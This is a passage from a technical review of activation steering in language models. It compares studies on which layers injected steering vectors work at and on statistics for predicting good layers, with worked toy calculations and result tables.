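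The size of the injected vector probably matters more for choosing a layer. Earlier work that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite found stronger resistance when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement. A vector of the same relative size might therefore do nothing at layer 2 and work at layer 15. *Chaos in reason* found that the disturbance's size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its starting size, which seems to conflict with a threshold. Both findings could hold if the response is weak and proportional for small disturbances and much steeper for larger ones.

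Later layers also compensate when a researcher removes a component from the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that disabling one attention layer could make another take over part of its role. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this repair is incomplete and noisy. Similar compensation could weaken the effect of a steering vector, though neither study injected one.

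### Vectors that later layers turn into something useful

Later layers may also need to transform a vector before it can take effect. Attention heads can do this by multiplying the vector by their own fixed weights and passing on the result, as already seen with trained vectors. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B and found that the transformed vectors from some heads pointed to similar output words for all three steering methods, so the heads can extract similar content from different vectors.

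In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to detect and name concepts injected into their activations. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, they injected vectors at layer 28 and followed the difference between the steered and unsteered streams to layer 41. They compared this difference with a "detection direction", the average difference at layer 41 over many concepts. For 18 new concepts, the cosine with this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41, so vectors that started out pointing in different directions had largely converged.

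They then fitted a map that predicts the difference at layer 41 from the vector injected at layer 28:

$$\delta_{41} \approx A v + b$$

For new concepts, the prediction had a cosine of 0.85 with the actual difference, compared with 0.44 for the rescaled original vector. Much of the map's success may come from the constant $b$, since the detection direction alone had a cosine of about 0.75 with the actual differences.

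The most useful test was to inject different vectors directly at layer 41. The predicted difference, which already had the form the intermediate layers would have given the injected vector, produced a detection probability of 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 from an ordinary injection at layer 28. The original concept vector produced only 0.326, close to the 0.309 from random noise of the same length. An injection at layer 41 can therefore still affect the report, although a researcher who tried only the original vector might have concluded otherwise.

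This comes close to the missing test of whether a learned map helps a vector transfer between layers. But Fonseca Rivera and Africa fitted their map to the effects of injections, while the maps described earlier link ordinary activations at two layers. They also measured whether the model reported an injection, not whether it talked or behaved differently. The model without their training transformed vectors in a similarly predictable way, but its version of the transformation did not trigger detection in the trained model.

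Training can also change how many layers a task needs. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B with injections at 83 per cent of its depth, it detected all of them, even though only about seven layers remained. Llama's failures with late injections in the sentence task may therefore reflect what its remaining layers had learned to do rather than a fixed minimum number of layers.

### A signal that weakens just before the output

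Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a signal that appears in layers well after the injection and then weakens near the output. They steered a 64-layer Qwen model at layers 21 to 42 while it processed the first turn of a conversation. Then they removed the vector and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The model could answer only by using what its attention layers had stored about the earlier tokens.

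The logit lens showed no sign of detection until about layer 48. The injection changed the probability of "yes" most around layers 58 to 62, where this probability approached 100 per cent. The probability then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The final probability of "yes" was 39.9 per cent if the prompt included a document explaining how such introspection could work, and 0.3 per cent without it.

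The signal that weakens in the later layers is an answer the model has derived from the stored effects of the injection. It is not the injected vector itself, because the researchers never added that vector to the token where the model answers. Information about which of nine concepts they had injected similarly peaked at layers 61 and 62 and then fell. Two larger models, each with 80 layers, also showed a weaker signal at the end.

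A learned tendency to answer "No" could be suppressing the signal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found features in Gemma 3 27B that promote "No" by default and that evidence of an injection can switch off. Removing directions linked to refusal raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and the false positive rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider this a plausible counterpart to their result, but they did not test whether the same features suppress the signal in Qwen.

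The drop could also be part of a more general process, since McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely next token. If that is happening here, the model may not be specifically suppressing reports about its internal state. Whatever the cause, a researcher who saw only the output produced without the document would probably conclude that the injection had done nothing.

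### Adding a vector and subtracting it later

The tracing experiments show how an injected vector changes, but not whether the model still depends on the vector itself. The add-and-subtract test by Shih and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that it does, since a function vector's task-specific effect survived only if they subtracted the vector late in the network.

Subtracting a large vector also steers the model in the opposite direction. Suppose that only 60 per cent of the vector is left by layer 15, and that earlier layers have also built a lasting representation of the task. Subtracting the full vector then leaves −40 per cent of it in the stream. This could push the model away from the task strongly enough to hide the effect of the lasting representation. The decay that Hahami and colleagues measured in Llama makes such an overshoot plausible.

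The formula given earlier for this test shows the same problem, because its result is zero whenever injecting at the second layer works as well as injecting at the first. Function vectors generally work at early and middle layers and do little at late ones, so their usual layer profile roughly predicts an effect that survives subtraction only at late layers. The experiment is still informative, because an exact balance in fourteen cases and at many layers would be a strange coincidence, but a negative push can hide the lasting effect without balancing it exactly.

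The effects that survive late subtraction are also hard to interpret. Comparison vectors began to affect the answer at layers 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. An injection can evidently leave behind changes that have little to do with the task, so Shih and colleagues do not claim to have found the depth at which a lasting task representation forms.

Two more controls would help test persistence. Subtracting the vector at the later layer without first adding it would show how strongly the subtraction steers on its own. Setting the stream's component along $v$ back to its unsteered value would remove only what is left of the vector. If the task effect still vanished with this second control, the case for persistence would be much stronger.

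### Steering without recreating the model's own state

In the main experiment of the same paper, Shih and colleagues tested whether steering works by reproducing the activation that correct examples would have produced. They copied the last token's activation, at one layer only, from a run with correct examples into the run with shuffled answers. If that activation contains the task, copying it should be enough for the model to perform the task.

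It had almost no effect, which supports their conclusion that steering can succeed without recreating the model's own state. The table gives each result as a share of the gain from copying the correct activations at the injection layer and every later layer.

| Change at the injection layer | Qwen, layer 7 | Llama, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct run's activation | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector at its effective length | 0.54 | 0.82 |
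| Add it at the length of the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Expected at that length if effect is proportional to length | 0.007 | 0.032 |

The last row shows the effect the short vectors would have if effect were proportional to length. It divides the effect at the effective length by the ratio between the two lengths, which is 77 for Qwen and 26 for Llama. In Qwen, the effect fell by about the same factor as the length. In Llama it fell further, but the 95 per cent interval for the short vector, −0.002 to 0.035, includes the proportional value. The failure of the short vectors therefore needs no special explanation, and the results give no sign that either model suppresses vectors below some threshold length. The vectors may need to be long because each unit of length has so little effect.

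The copied activation may have failed because the earlier tokens still contained the shuffled examples. If the task's attention heads, which come in later layers, attended to those examples again, copying one activation could hardly help. Hendel, Geva and Globerson found that replacing an activation at a well-chosen layer preserved most of the accuracy that examples provide. Shih and colleagues' result therefore applies only to the layers and positions they chose, and they acknowledge that a task state could exist elsewhere or form later.

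They also show that an edit can change a state that the model uses. They trained a Qwen model to follow a series of moves between eight states and write down the current state after each move. At layer 12, they changed the internal representation of one part of the state but left the written text alone. The model's next answer matched the result of applying the next move to the edited state in 80 per cent of cases for one set of rules and 91 per cent for another, compared with about 2 per cent for equally complex edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit had not simply favoured one answer.

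On the first set of rules, a function vector produced the desired next state 64 per cent of the time, somewhat less often than the successful edit. At layer 12, the two changes had a median cosine of only 0.25, and at most 13.4 per cent of the function vector's squared length lay in the part of the stream that the edit had changed. This comparison cannot rule out that later layers convert the function vector into the same state.

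In a further test on the word tasks, Shih and colleagues switched which of two labels was correct. The unsteered models usually followed the new assignment, but the effect of steering did not reverse. This makes it unlikely that the vector simply carries an instruction to choose the correct answer.

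## Predicting the effective layers without steering

A layer sweep is slow because it requires new steered outputs for every combination of layer and strength. Several groups have therefore looked for a statistic that predicts the best layers from unsteered activations, usually those already collected to build the steering vector. Such a statistic could also help explain why some layers work. For instance, if steering works best at layers where the examples give similar directions, the quality of the vector is probably part of the reason.

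### Where a probe reads a concept best

A common shortcut is to train a probe at each layer and steer at the layers where the probes are most accurate, on the assumption that the concept is easiest to change there. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) describes one such method, which ranks layers by probing accuracy and intervenes at the top few.

Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in their three multimodal models. They trained probes to recognise five emotions in recordings or pictures, applied them to text, and noted the layer where the probes worked best. To find the best layer for steering, they injected each layer's own emotion vectors and had a classifier score the replies. The last column of the table gives predictions from a formula discussed below. The last layer has a relative depth of 1.

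| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Predicted steering layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 (depth 1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 16 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 10 |

The best layer for probing ranged from about a third of the way through the model to the end, while the best layer for steering stayed near the middle or somewhat later. In Qwen, adding the joy vector at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, no more than a random vector did, while adding it at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15. The paper's headline figure of a 26-fold difference compares layer 27 with injection at four layers at once. The difference between layers 18 and 27 alone is about sevenfold, and the 95 per cent interval for the increase at layer 18 just includes zero.

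Layer 27 is also Qwen's last layer, so no later layer could process the vector. A probe can still work there because it uses only the information present at that layer.

Probing accuracy still correlated with the steering effect across layers, at 0.36 to 0.55 in the three models, but the layer where it peaks is an unreliable guide to the best steering layer. The MiniCPM row is the least certain, because steering that model towards joy at four layers together had no clear effect. Its "best" steering layer may be the highest point of a nearly flat curve.

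A probe can also fail to rank layers because it does well at all of them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B for several kinds of short question that were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer. When scores are this close, which layer comes top depends largely on chance. For prompts that continue a sequence, such as a list of months, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer overall. For arithmetic, the probe's layer happened to work well, raising the probability by 0.113, compared with 0.130 at the best layer.

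The 93 per cent may not even show that the concept was readable. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer. If the probe had to separate those 10 from the rest, always answering "no" would have been 98 per cent accurate.

### Combining readability with the layers that remain

Wang and colleagues propose that a good steering layer needs both a readable concept and enough layers afterwards. Let $p(l)$ be the probe's accuracy at layer $l$ and $L$ the number of the last layer. The predicted steering effect is

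$$\mathrm{effect}(l) \propto \max(0,\, p(l) - \theta)\times\max(0,\, L - l - \tau)$$

Here $\theta$ is the accuracy above which steering starts to work, and $\tau$ is the number of final layers that contribute nothing. The formula combines roughly the same two factors as the earlier simplified model.

The prediction was exact for Qwen, one layer off for Phi-4 and nine layers off for MiniCPM. The two successes are weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues chose $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately for each model to match its steering peak. The chosen $\tau$ was 0 for Qwen but 14 for Phi-4, almost half its layers.

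The MiniCPM result is more informative because no choice of thresholds could have made the prediction right. The second factor can only shrink with depth, and after the probe's best layer the first factor can't exceed its value there, so the formula can never predict a steering peak later than the probing peak. In MiniCPM, steering peaked nine layers later. Either a third factor matters, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or the measured steering peak is mostly noise.

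### Separation along the steering direction

The discriminability index, d′, measures how cleanly the examples with the concept separate from those without it. Braun had used it to predict which datasets give good steering vectors, and Hundia and colleagues used it to choose layers. It differs from a probe's accuracy in looking only along the steering vector $v$ itself. Each training activation $a$ gets a position on the line through the two group averages:

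$$\kappa_a = 2\,\frac{(a-\mu)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the averages. This puts the average with the concept at +1 and the average without it at −1. The index is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

$$d' = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(s_+^2 + s_-^2\right)}}$$

where $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are the variances of the positions in each group.

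The four toy sentences from the start of the report show the calculation. The steering vector is (3, −1, 0), with squared length 10, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1.5, 1). For the cheerful sentence at (3, 1, 2), the difference from the midpoint is (0.5, −0.5, 1). Its dot product with the vector is 2, which gives a position of 2 × 2 / 10 = 0.4. The other cheerful sentence is at 1.6, and the gloomy ones are at −0.8 and −1.2. The variances are 0.36 and 0.04, with an average of 0.2, so

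$$d' = \frac{2}{\sqrt{0.2}} \approx 4.5.$$

If the sentences at another layer were twice as spread out around the same averages, d′ would fall to 2.2.

As two groups move further apart, d′ keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off. For two bell-shaped groups of equal spread, the best dividing point classifies 84 per cent of examples correctly when d′ is 2, 99.4 per cent when it is 5, and practically all of them when it is 10. For three of the five behaviours that Hundia and colleagues tested, the highest d′ was between about 5 and 10. d′ can distinguish between layers in this range even though their accuracies would be almost the same.

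On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83 per cent of the improvement available at the best layer. Testing the three layers with the highest d′ and keeping the best raised this to 97 per cent. Testing one layer takes 5 steered runs and testing three takes 15, compared with 110 for the full sweep, so d′ serves more to shorten the sweep than to replace it.

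The median doesn't show the cases where the chosen layer worked poorly. For sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, steering at the chosen layer gave an accuracy of 0.82, below the unsteered 0.86. The largest shortfalls were for hallucination in all three models, even though its examples separated very well. Clean separation at a layer evidently doesn't guarantee that steering there works best.

In free text, the result depended on how Hundia and colleagues built the vector. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 89 per cent of the available improvement when they averaged activations over a reply, 80 per cent when they used activations from just before the reply, and only 33 per cent when they used activations from the reply's last token. With last-token vectors for hallucination in Gemma 2 9B, steering at that layer left the score at 0.24, while steering at the best layer raised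 it to 0.74.

These figures lack a comparison with a random layer or a fixed middle layer. The sweep left out the first ten layers, and if the effective band is wide, a layer picked at random from those tested might also achieve much of the improvement.

### Agreement between examples

A difference in means can be a poor summary if the examples point in different directions. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, score layers by both separation and agreement:

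$$S_l = D_l + C_l, \qquad D_l = \frac{B_l}{B_l + W_l}, \qquad C_l = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\delta_i, v_l)$$

$B_l$ is the variance between the groups along the steering direction, and $W_l$ is the variance within them. Each $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two activations in one pair of examples, and $C_l$ is 1 if every $\delta_i$ points in exactly the direction of the steering vector.

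The separation term contains nothing that d′ doesn't. For groups of equal size,

$$D = \frac{d'^2}{d'^2 + 4}$$

so ranking layers by $D$ or by d′ gives the same order if both come from the same activations. In the toy example, $D$ is 20/24, or 0.83. The consistency term $C$ is 0.97, because the two pairs differ by (2, 0, 0) and (4, −2, 0), which both point close to (3, −1, 0).

Consistency can be perfect even when separation is poor. Suppose three gloomy sentences lie at −10, 0 and 10 on a line, and their cheerful counterparts at −7, 3 and 13. Every pair differs by exactly 3, so $C$ is 1. But the sentences vary so much in topic that the two groups overlap almost completely, and $D$ is only 0.03. Adding 3 to a new gloomy sentence would still move it to where its cheerful counterpart lies.

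An independent test suggests that LayerNavigator works well under favourable conditions. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, steered at every layer to find the best one. In eight of the nine combinations of model and persona in their main results, LayerNavigator's choice for a difference-in-means vector was within two layers of the best. In the ninth, which used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 23 layers away, but the steered model scored 0.93 and the unsteered one 0.94, so the location of the best layer may mean little there. Le and Le also report that rewording the training prompts without changing their meaning can move the chosen layer by up to 17 layers, and their detailed results include average shifts of 20 for vectors built by another method.

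Robertson and colleagues use agreement alone. They take the activations at the last token before the reply, for 500 pairs of examples per concept. Their "prompt-boundary alignment" is the average cosine similarity between the differences from any two pairs:

$$A_l = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\delta_i,\delta_j)$$

The alignment $A$ is closely related to LayerNavigator's consistency term $C$. If the differences have similar lengths, $A$ is approximately $C^2$, so the two measures rank layers in nearly the same order. For example, a consistency of 0.5 corresponds to an alignment of about 0.25.

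Robertson and colleagues use the alignment to restrict their automatic search over layers and strengths to the 15 layers where it is highest. This cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95 per cent of the best result by 39.8 per cent, from 13.7 to 8.2, and barely changed the final scores. The restriction clearly lowered scores in 8 of 60 combinations of concept and model, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. Most of these failures occurred where alignment before the reply and alignment during the reply followed unrelated patterns across layers. The steering vectors came from the replies, so in those cases the alignment statistic described different activations from the ones that mattered.

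Restricting the search to any 15 layers would probably produce part of the saving, because each search counts as finished when it reaches 95 per cent of its own best result, which takes fewer trials when there are fewer settings to try. The main results don't include a comparison with 15 random layers or the middle 15. In Gemma 2 2B, 15 layers are more than half the model, so excluding the rest is a modest achievement. The Llama 3.3 70B results are better evidence that agreement helps to locate good layers, because 15 layers are less than a fifth of that model, yet the average final score rose by 0.8 points and the saving was 42.7 per cent.

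Agreement may also predict whether a concept has a good layer at all. For some concepts, the five pairs of opposing instructions give similar directions for any one question, but the direction changes from question to question. Robertson and colleagues found that these concepts took longer to tune (a correlation of 0.44) and reached lower scores (−0.46).

### A score that rewards disagreement

In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen and colleagues propose a selector that favours nearly the opposite. They also take the difference between the activations in each pair, after rescaling every coordinate to a standard spread. They treat each difference as a point, join the points with the shortest possible network of straight lines (a minimum spanning tree), and steer at the layer where this network is longest. A long network means that the differences vary a great deal from pair to pair.

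They prove that their score and separability can rank layers in opposite orders. Keep the two group averages fixed and multiply the spread of the examples around them by $\sigma$. If the rescaling of coordinates also stays fixed, the tree becomes $\sigma$ times as long, while separability becomes

$$D(\sigma) = \frac{B}{B + \sigma^2 W}$$

which falls as $\sigma$ grows. The toy sentences show the effect, leaving out the rescaling. With only two pairs, the tree is a single line between two points.

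| Statistic | Original sentences | Spread doubled |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Separability, $D$ | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Consistency, $C$ | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Length of the tree | 2.8 | 5.7 |

The steering vector is (3, −1, 0) in both columns. The proof concerns hypothetical versions of one layer that differ only in spread. Real layers differ in many other ways, so the scores may still agree on which layer is best.

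Nguyen and colleagues compared the selectors on six personas in five models, always adding the raw difference in means at strength 1. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the persona when steering at a single layer. The last column shows results for a variant of TopoSteer that scales every difference to length 1 before building the tree.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | Separability only | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, equal lengths |
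|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

They also steered at two and three layers at once, which gives 15 comparisons in total. The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of them, but that count uses the better of TopoSteer's two variants in each comparison. The standard variant alone won seven, lost seven and tied one.

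In the two larger Qwen models, every selector scored within two points of choosing layers at random, whatever the number of layers. Steering hardly improved these models, so even a perfect selector could not have helped much. Most of the evidence for any selector in this study therefore comes from the three smaller models.

### What the successes say about the vector

Separability alone did worse than random layers in 10 of the 15 comparisons, whereas d′ succeeded, even though the two should rank layers in the same order apart from the rescaling. The results may differ because the studies tested the measures differently. Hundia and colleagues tuned the strength at each layer and compared the outcome with the best layer, while Nguyen and colleagues used one strength throughout and compared the outcome with random layers. A layer could achieve 83 per cent of the possible improvement and still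 be no better than a typical layer in the band. Several of the deficits are also small. With one layer, separability trailed random choice by only 0.3 points in Llama 8B and Qwen 32B, and by 2.8 in Qwen 3B.

The same table allows a cleaner test of consistency, because LayerNavigator's score is separability plus the consistency term. With the same models, vectors and strength, adding that term improved the result in 11 of the 15 comparisons. This suggests that agreement between examples provides information about a layer that separability misses. LayerNavigator also beat random choice in all five models when steering at one layer, though by only 0.02 points in Qwen 7B.

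Robertson and colleagues search the layers where the pairs' differences point in similar directions, but the success of TopoSteer's equal-length variant in Qwen 3B is hard to reconcile with that approach. When every difference has length 1, the squared distance between two points is $2(1-\cos)$, so lower cosines make longer lines. The variant therefore tends to favour layers where the differences point in different directions. With three layers for conscientiousness, it selected layers 33 to 35, the last three in the model, and scored 84.9 per cent. LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23 and scored 51.6 per cent.

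Spread is an odd reason for a vector to work, since the average of widely scattered differences should be less representative of them. The score may instead track something else that increases with depth, such as the length of the raw difference in means, which determined the dose in these tests. A rule that always steers at the last few layers would have been the natural check, but the main comparison doesn't include one. A direct push towards one answer is a less likely explanation, because the matching answer was "Yes" for half of the training pairs and "No" for the other half. If the test questions were similarly balanced, favouring one word would help on half of them and hurt on the rest.

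Nguyen and colleagues examined whether this "Yes" and "No" format explains why the selectors disagree. The format splits the differences into two equal clusters unrelated to the persona. Removing the axis between the clusters changed the separability ranking but brought it closer to TopoSteer's ranking on only one of the six tasks.

Separability, consistency and spread describe the examples at the layer where the vector comes from, but they don't measure what later layers do with an injection. If separability or consistency predicts the best layer in a same-layer sweep, it is probably because some layers give better vectors than others. High separability means the vector is long compared with the ordinary variation along its direction, so adding it moves a typical activation clearly into the other group. High consistency means the average vector fits most individual examples. Neither explains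 why steering would stop working late in the network, unless the vectors get worse there. The transfer grid proposed earlier would test this interpretation by showing whether the statistics still predict which vectors work when all are injected at the same layer.

### Alignment with the output

Billa instead relates each layer to the output, using the logit lens to measure the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring token at layer $l$ is already the correct answer.

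$$A_{\mathrm{lin}}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : \text{top logit-lens token at layer } l = \text{correct answer } t_i\,\}$$

The prompts cover arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes such as plurals, and analogies, and every answer is one token long. Billa computes a steering vector for one answer, such as "Spanish", by subtracting the average activation for all other prompts from the average for prompts with that answer. The steering effect is how much the vector raises the probability of "Spanish" on the other prompts.

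In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the logit-lens score was zero up to layer 15 and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. Steering had almost no effect at the middle layer and worked best at layers 22 to 24. Across layers, the score correlated with the steering effect at 0.63 to 0.92, depending on the model and type of question. When Billa excluded the last layer, steering at the layer with the highest score gave at least 99.6 per cent of the best possible effect for all five types of question. With the last layer included, the highest score for geography was at layer 25, where steering had about 0.1 per cent of the best effect.

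Depth alone could explain much of this correlation, since both the score and the steering effect increase towards the end of the model. After controlling for layer number, the correlation was 0.51 across all five question types, and for geography it was not statistically significant. Always steering at the next-to-last layer, which takes no computation to choose, gave between 79 and 100 per cent of the best effect.

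Billa also added small random vectors at each layer and recorded how much they changed the output. This measurement uses no information about the concept's direction, but its correlation with the steering effect for arithmetic was −0.99, stronger than the logit-lens score's 0.72. It also correlated more strongly than the logit-lens score for sequences and analogies.

There is better evidence that the measure predicts which concepts can be steered. Across 24 pairs of opposites and categories, such as Europe and Asia, the highest logit-lens score at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both. Without them, the correlation stayed above 0.8 in the larger models but fell to about 0.5 in two smaller ones.

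Billa's explanation is that the output matrix acts on the steering vector almost directly, so steering works if the vector itself raises the target token's logit. The exceptions support this. The logit lens gave the right answer for odd and even numbers fairly often, but steering barely worked for them. When Billa applied the output matrix to the steering vector, "odd" ranked below 13,000th by logit.

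### One word or a whole reply

The emotion experiments are evidence against using the logit lens to find the best layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering worked best around layers 17 to 20, where the logit lens still ranked the name of the target emotion roughly 10,000th. The name entered the top 50 only at layer 23, and by layers 25 to 27 the steering effect was close to zero. Billa's score would have been zero at the best layers and highest at layers where steering had almost no effect.

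Most of the difference probably comes from how success was defined. Billa scored the probability of a single, fixed word, which a vector can raise from a late layer with little further processing. Wang and colleagues scored the emotion of replies up to 80 tokens long. A joyful reply needs many different words that suit the prompt, and a constant push towards "joy" does not supply them.

However, late layers are not always best when the answer is one word. The function vectors for capital cities described earlier worked best at layers well before the answer became readable, probably because the model still had to work out a different capital for each country. Billa's vector, by contrast, pushes every prompt towards the same answer.

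Billa's test on refusal also fits this account. Refusal has no single correct token, so Billa used the separability of the refusal direction instead of the logit lens. In a 16-layer Llama model, steering worked from about layer 8, the middle of the network, onwards. Even within this paper, the claim that middle layers fail holds for particular answers but not for behaviour in general.

It is also unclear whether steering fails at the middle layers because of where the vector is injected or where it was extracted. In one demonstration, Billa made Gemma 2 2B complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France" by steering at layer 22 with the vector from that layer. Steering at layer 13 with the layer-13 vector changed nothing, but the layer-22 vector might well work there. If so, the logit-lens score would predict where to extract the vector, and many more layers would work for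 injection than the score indicates.

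## Choosing layers for each input and steering several layers at once

All of these selectors choose layers for a whole dataset, and most layer sweeps report averages over many prompts, which can hide differences between prompts. Suppose steering works at layers 10 to 12 for a third of the prompts, at layers 13 to 15 for another third, and at layers 16 to 18 for the rest. The average would show an effect across all nine layers, even though steering works at only three of them for any given prompt and steering at any one layer fails for two thirds of the prompts.

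### Predicting the best layer for each prompt

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how much the best layer varies between questions in 13 of the multiple-choice datasets from Tan and colleagues. The best layer for a question was the one with the highest steerability, meaning that preference for the matching answer rose most steeply with steering strength. On average, it was 3.8 layers away from the dataset's best fixed layer in Llama 2 7B and 6.5 layers away in Qwen 1.5 14B. Steering each question at its own best layer raised mean steerability by 55 per cent in Llama and 86 per cent in Qwen.

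These gains are upper limits, because a question's best layer can never do worse than the fixed one and finding it requires knowing the matching answer. Gadgil and colleagues therefore built W2S, which predicts the layer from the prompt alone. They recorded the best layer for 400 training questions per dataset, embedded each prompt with a separate text-embedding model, and trained a small network to predict the layer from the embedding. The table shows mean steerability on new questions for ordinary difference-in-means steering vectors and for steering vectors that another small network predicts for each prompt.

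| Model | Steering vector | One fixed layer | Layer predicted by W2S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Difference in means | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 7B | Predicted for each prompt | 2.10 | 2.36 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | Difference in means | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | Predicted for each prompt | 1.89 | 2.07 |
| Qwen3 32B | Difference in means | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | Predicted for each prompt | 0.87 | 0.98 |

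With difference-in-means vectors, W2S improved on the fixed layer by 19 per cent in Llama 2 and 12 per cent in Qwen 1.5, about a third and a seventh of the respective upper limits.

The Qwen3 results suggest that a poor match between the vector and the prompt causes much of the variation. Changing only the layer for each prompt raised steerability from 0.23 to 0.99, while changing only the vector raised it to 0.87. Changing both gave no improvement over changing the layer alone.

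A tiny constructed model in the same paper shows how the best layer can depend on the input. Its second layer replaces negative numbers with zero. The steering vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. One input has the activation (1, −32) at layer 1. Adding the layer-1 vector gives (2, −38), which becomes (2, 0) at layer 2, so the −6 has no effect. The −6 does affect a second input, whose activation changes from (1, 16) to (2, 10). The behaviour score rises with the first number. As the second number grows, the score falls, levels off, then rises. Both inputs score 1 without steering. The first input scores 3 when steered at layer 1 and 0 when steered at layer 2. The second scores 0 at layer 1 and 6 at layer 2. The numbers are hand-picked, so the example shows only that such cases can exist.

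In the two older models, steering each question at its second-best or third-best layer still beat the fixed layer on average, but steering at its fourth-best did not. A question therefore usually has more than one good layer. Still, the best layer beat the fixed layer by 55 per cent in Llama and 86 per cent in Qwen, so steerability must fall by at least a third in Llama and almost half in Qwen between the best layer and the fourth-best.

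The fixed layer must also be among the top three for some questions, or it could not match the average of the fourth-best layers. It moved 75 per cent of questions in the right direction in Llama and 83 per cent in Qwen. If a layer with no real effect moves half the questions the right way by chance, then about half the questions in Llama and two thirds in Qwen responded to steering at the fixed layer. The bands for different questions therefore seem to overlap much more than in the example with three separate groups.

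### When the best layer depends on the answer

In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) chose several layers for each prompt. They tested six traits in Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, which both have 32 layers, using yes-or-no questions about statements such as "I hate helping others". For each prompt, they tried each of the 4,960 possible sets of three layers and kept the set that most raised the probability of the answer that matches the trait. They also trained a small network to predict the layers from the prompt, much as W2S does.

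The table gives the average rise in that probability, in percentage points, across the six traits. It covers only prompts where the unsteered model gave the matching answer a probability below 99 per cent.

| Three layers steered | Llama 3 8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set chosen by LayerNavigator | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Fixed set with the highest average single-layer effects | 24.1 | 14.6 |
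| Best set for a different prompt with the same matching answer | 29.0 | 14.9 |
| Set predicted from the prompt | 30.3 | 15.1 |
| Best set for this prompt | 32.5 | 21.7 |

The third row is a control in which Nelwan and Wicaksono swapped the chosen layers between prompts with the same matching answer. In Llama, more than half of the advantage over the better fixed set remained after the swap, so that part depends on whether the matching answer is "Yes" or "No". Swapping layers between prompts with opposite answers did far worse. For the trait of wanting to maximise one's impact on the world, the gain was 30 points with layers from same-answer prompts and 13 with layers from opposite-answer prompts.

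The likely reason is that at some layers the steering vector partly represents the word "Yes" instead of the trait. The fixed set of layers with the highest average effects helped Llama on questions where "Yes" was the matching answer and often harmed it where "No" was. If so, changing layers for each prompt avoids this flaw in the vectors rather than finding the depth at which the model processes the trait for that prompt.

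The paper treats the remaining gap between a prompt's own layers and the swapped ones as evidence of structure specific to the prompt. But a prompt's own set could not do worse than a swapped one, because the search chose it after testing every set on that prompt. A better test is whether a network can predict this structure for new prompts. The predicted layers beat the swapped ones by only 1.3 points in Llama and 0.2 in Aya, and did better for 7 of the 12 combinations of trait and model. The comparison is rough, since the swapped sets came from a search that used the correct answers, but it suggests that the network mostly learned which answer to favour.

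Gadgil and colleagues did not include a control of this kind, so the answer format may also explain part of W2S's gains. It probably doesn't explain all of them, because W2S still helped Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 when the vector itself was fitted to each prompt.

The two studies also report different spreads for the best layer. In Llama 2, an average of 24 of the 32 layers were best for at least one of the 400 training questions. In Llama 3, only three to seven different layers were ever best for a given trait, and in Aya four to twelve. The Llama 3 and Aya counts cover fewer prompts and leave out those with almost no room for improvement. If steering has little effect on a prompt at any layer, the "best" layer may mean little.

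Variation between prompts therefore widens the average band somewhat, but the data do not support the claim that a wide band is mostly a collection of unrelated narrow ones.

### What changes when injections add up

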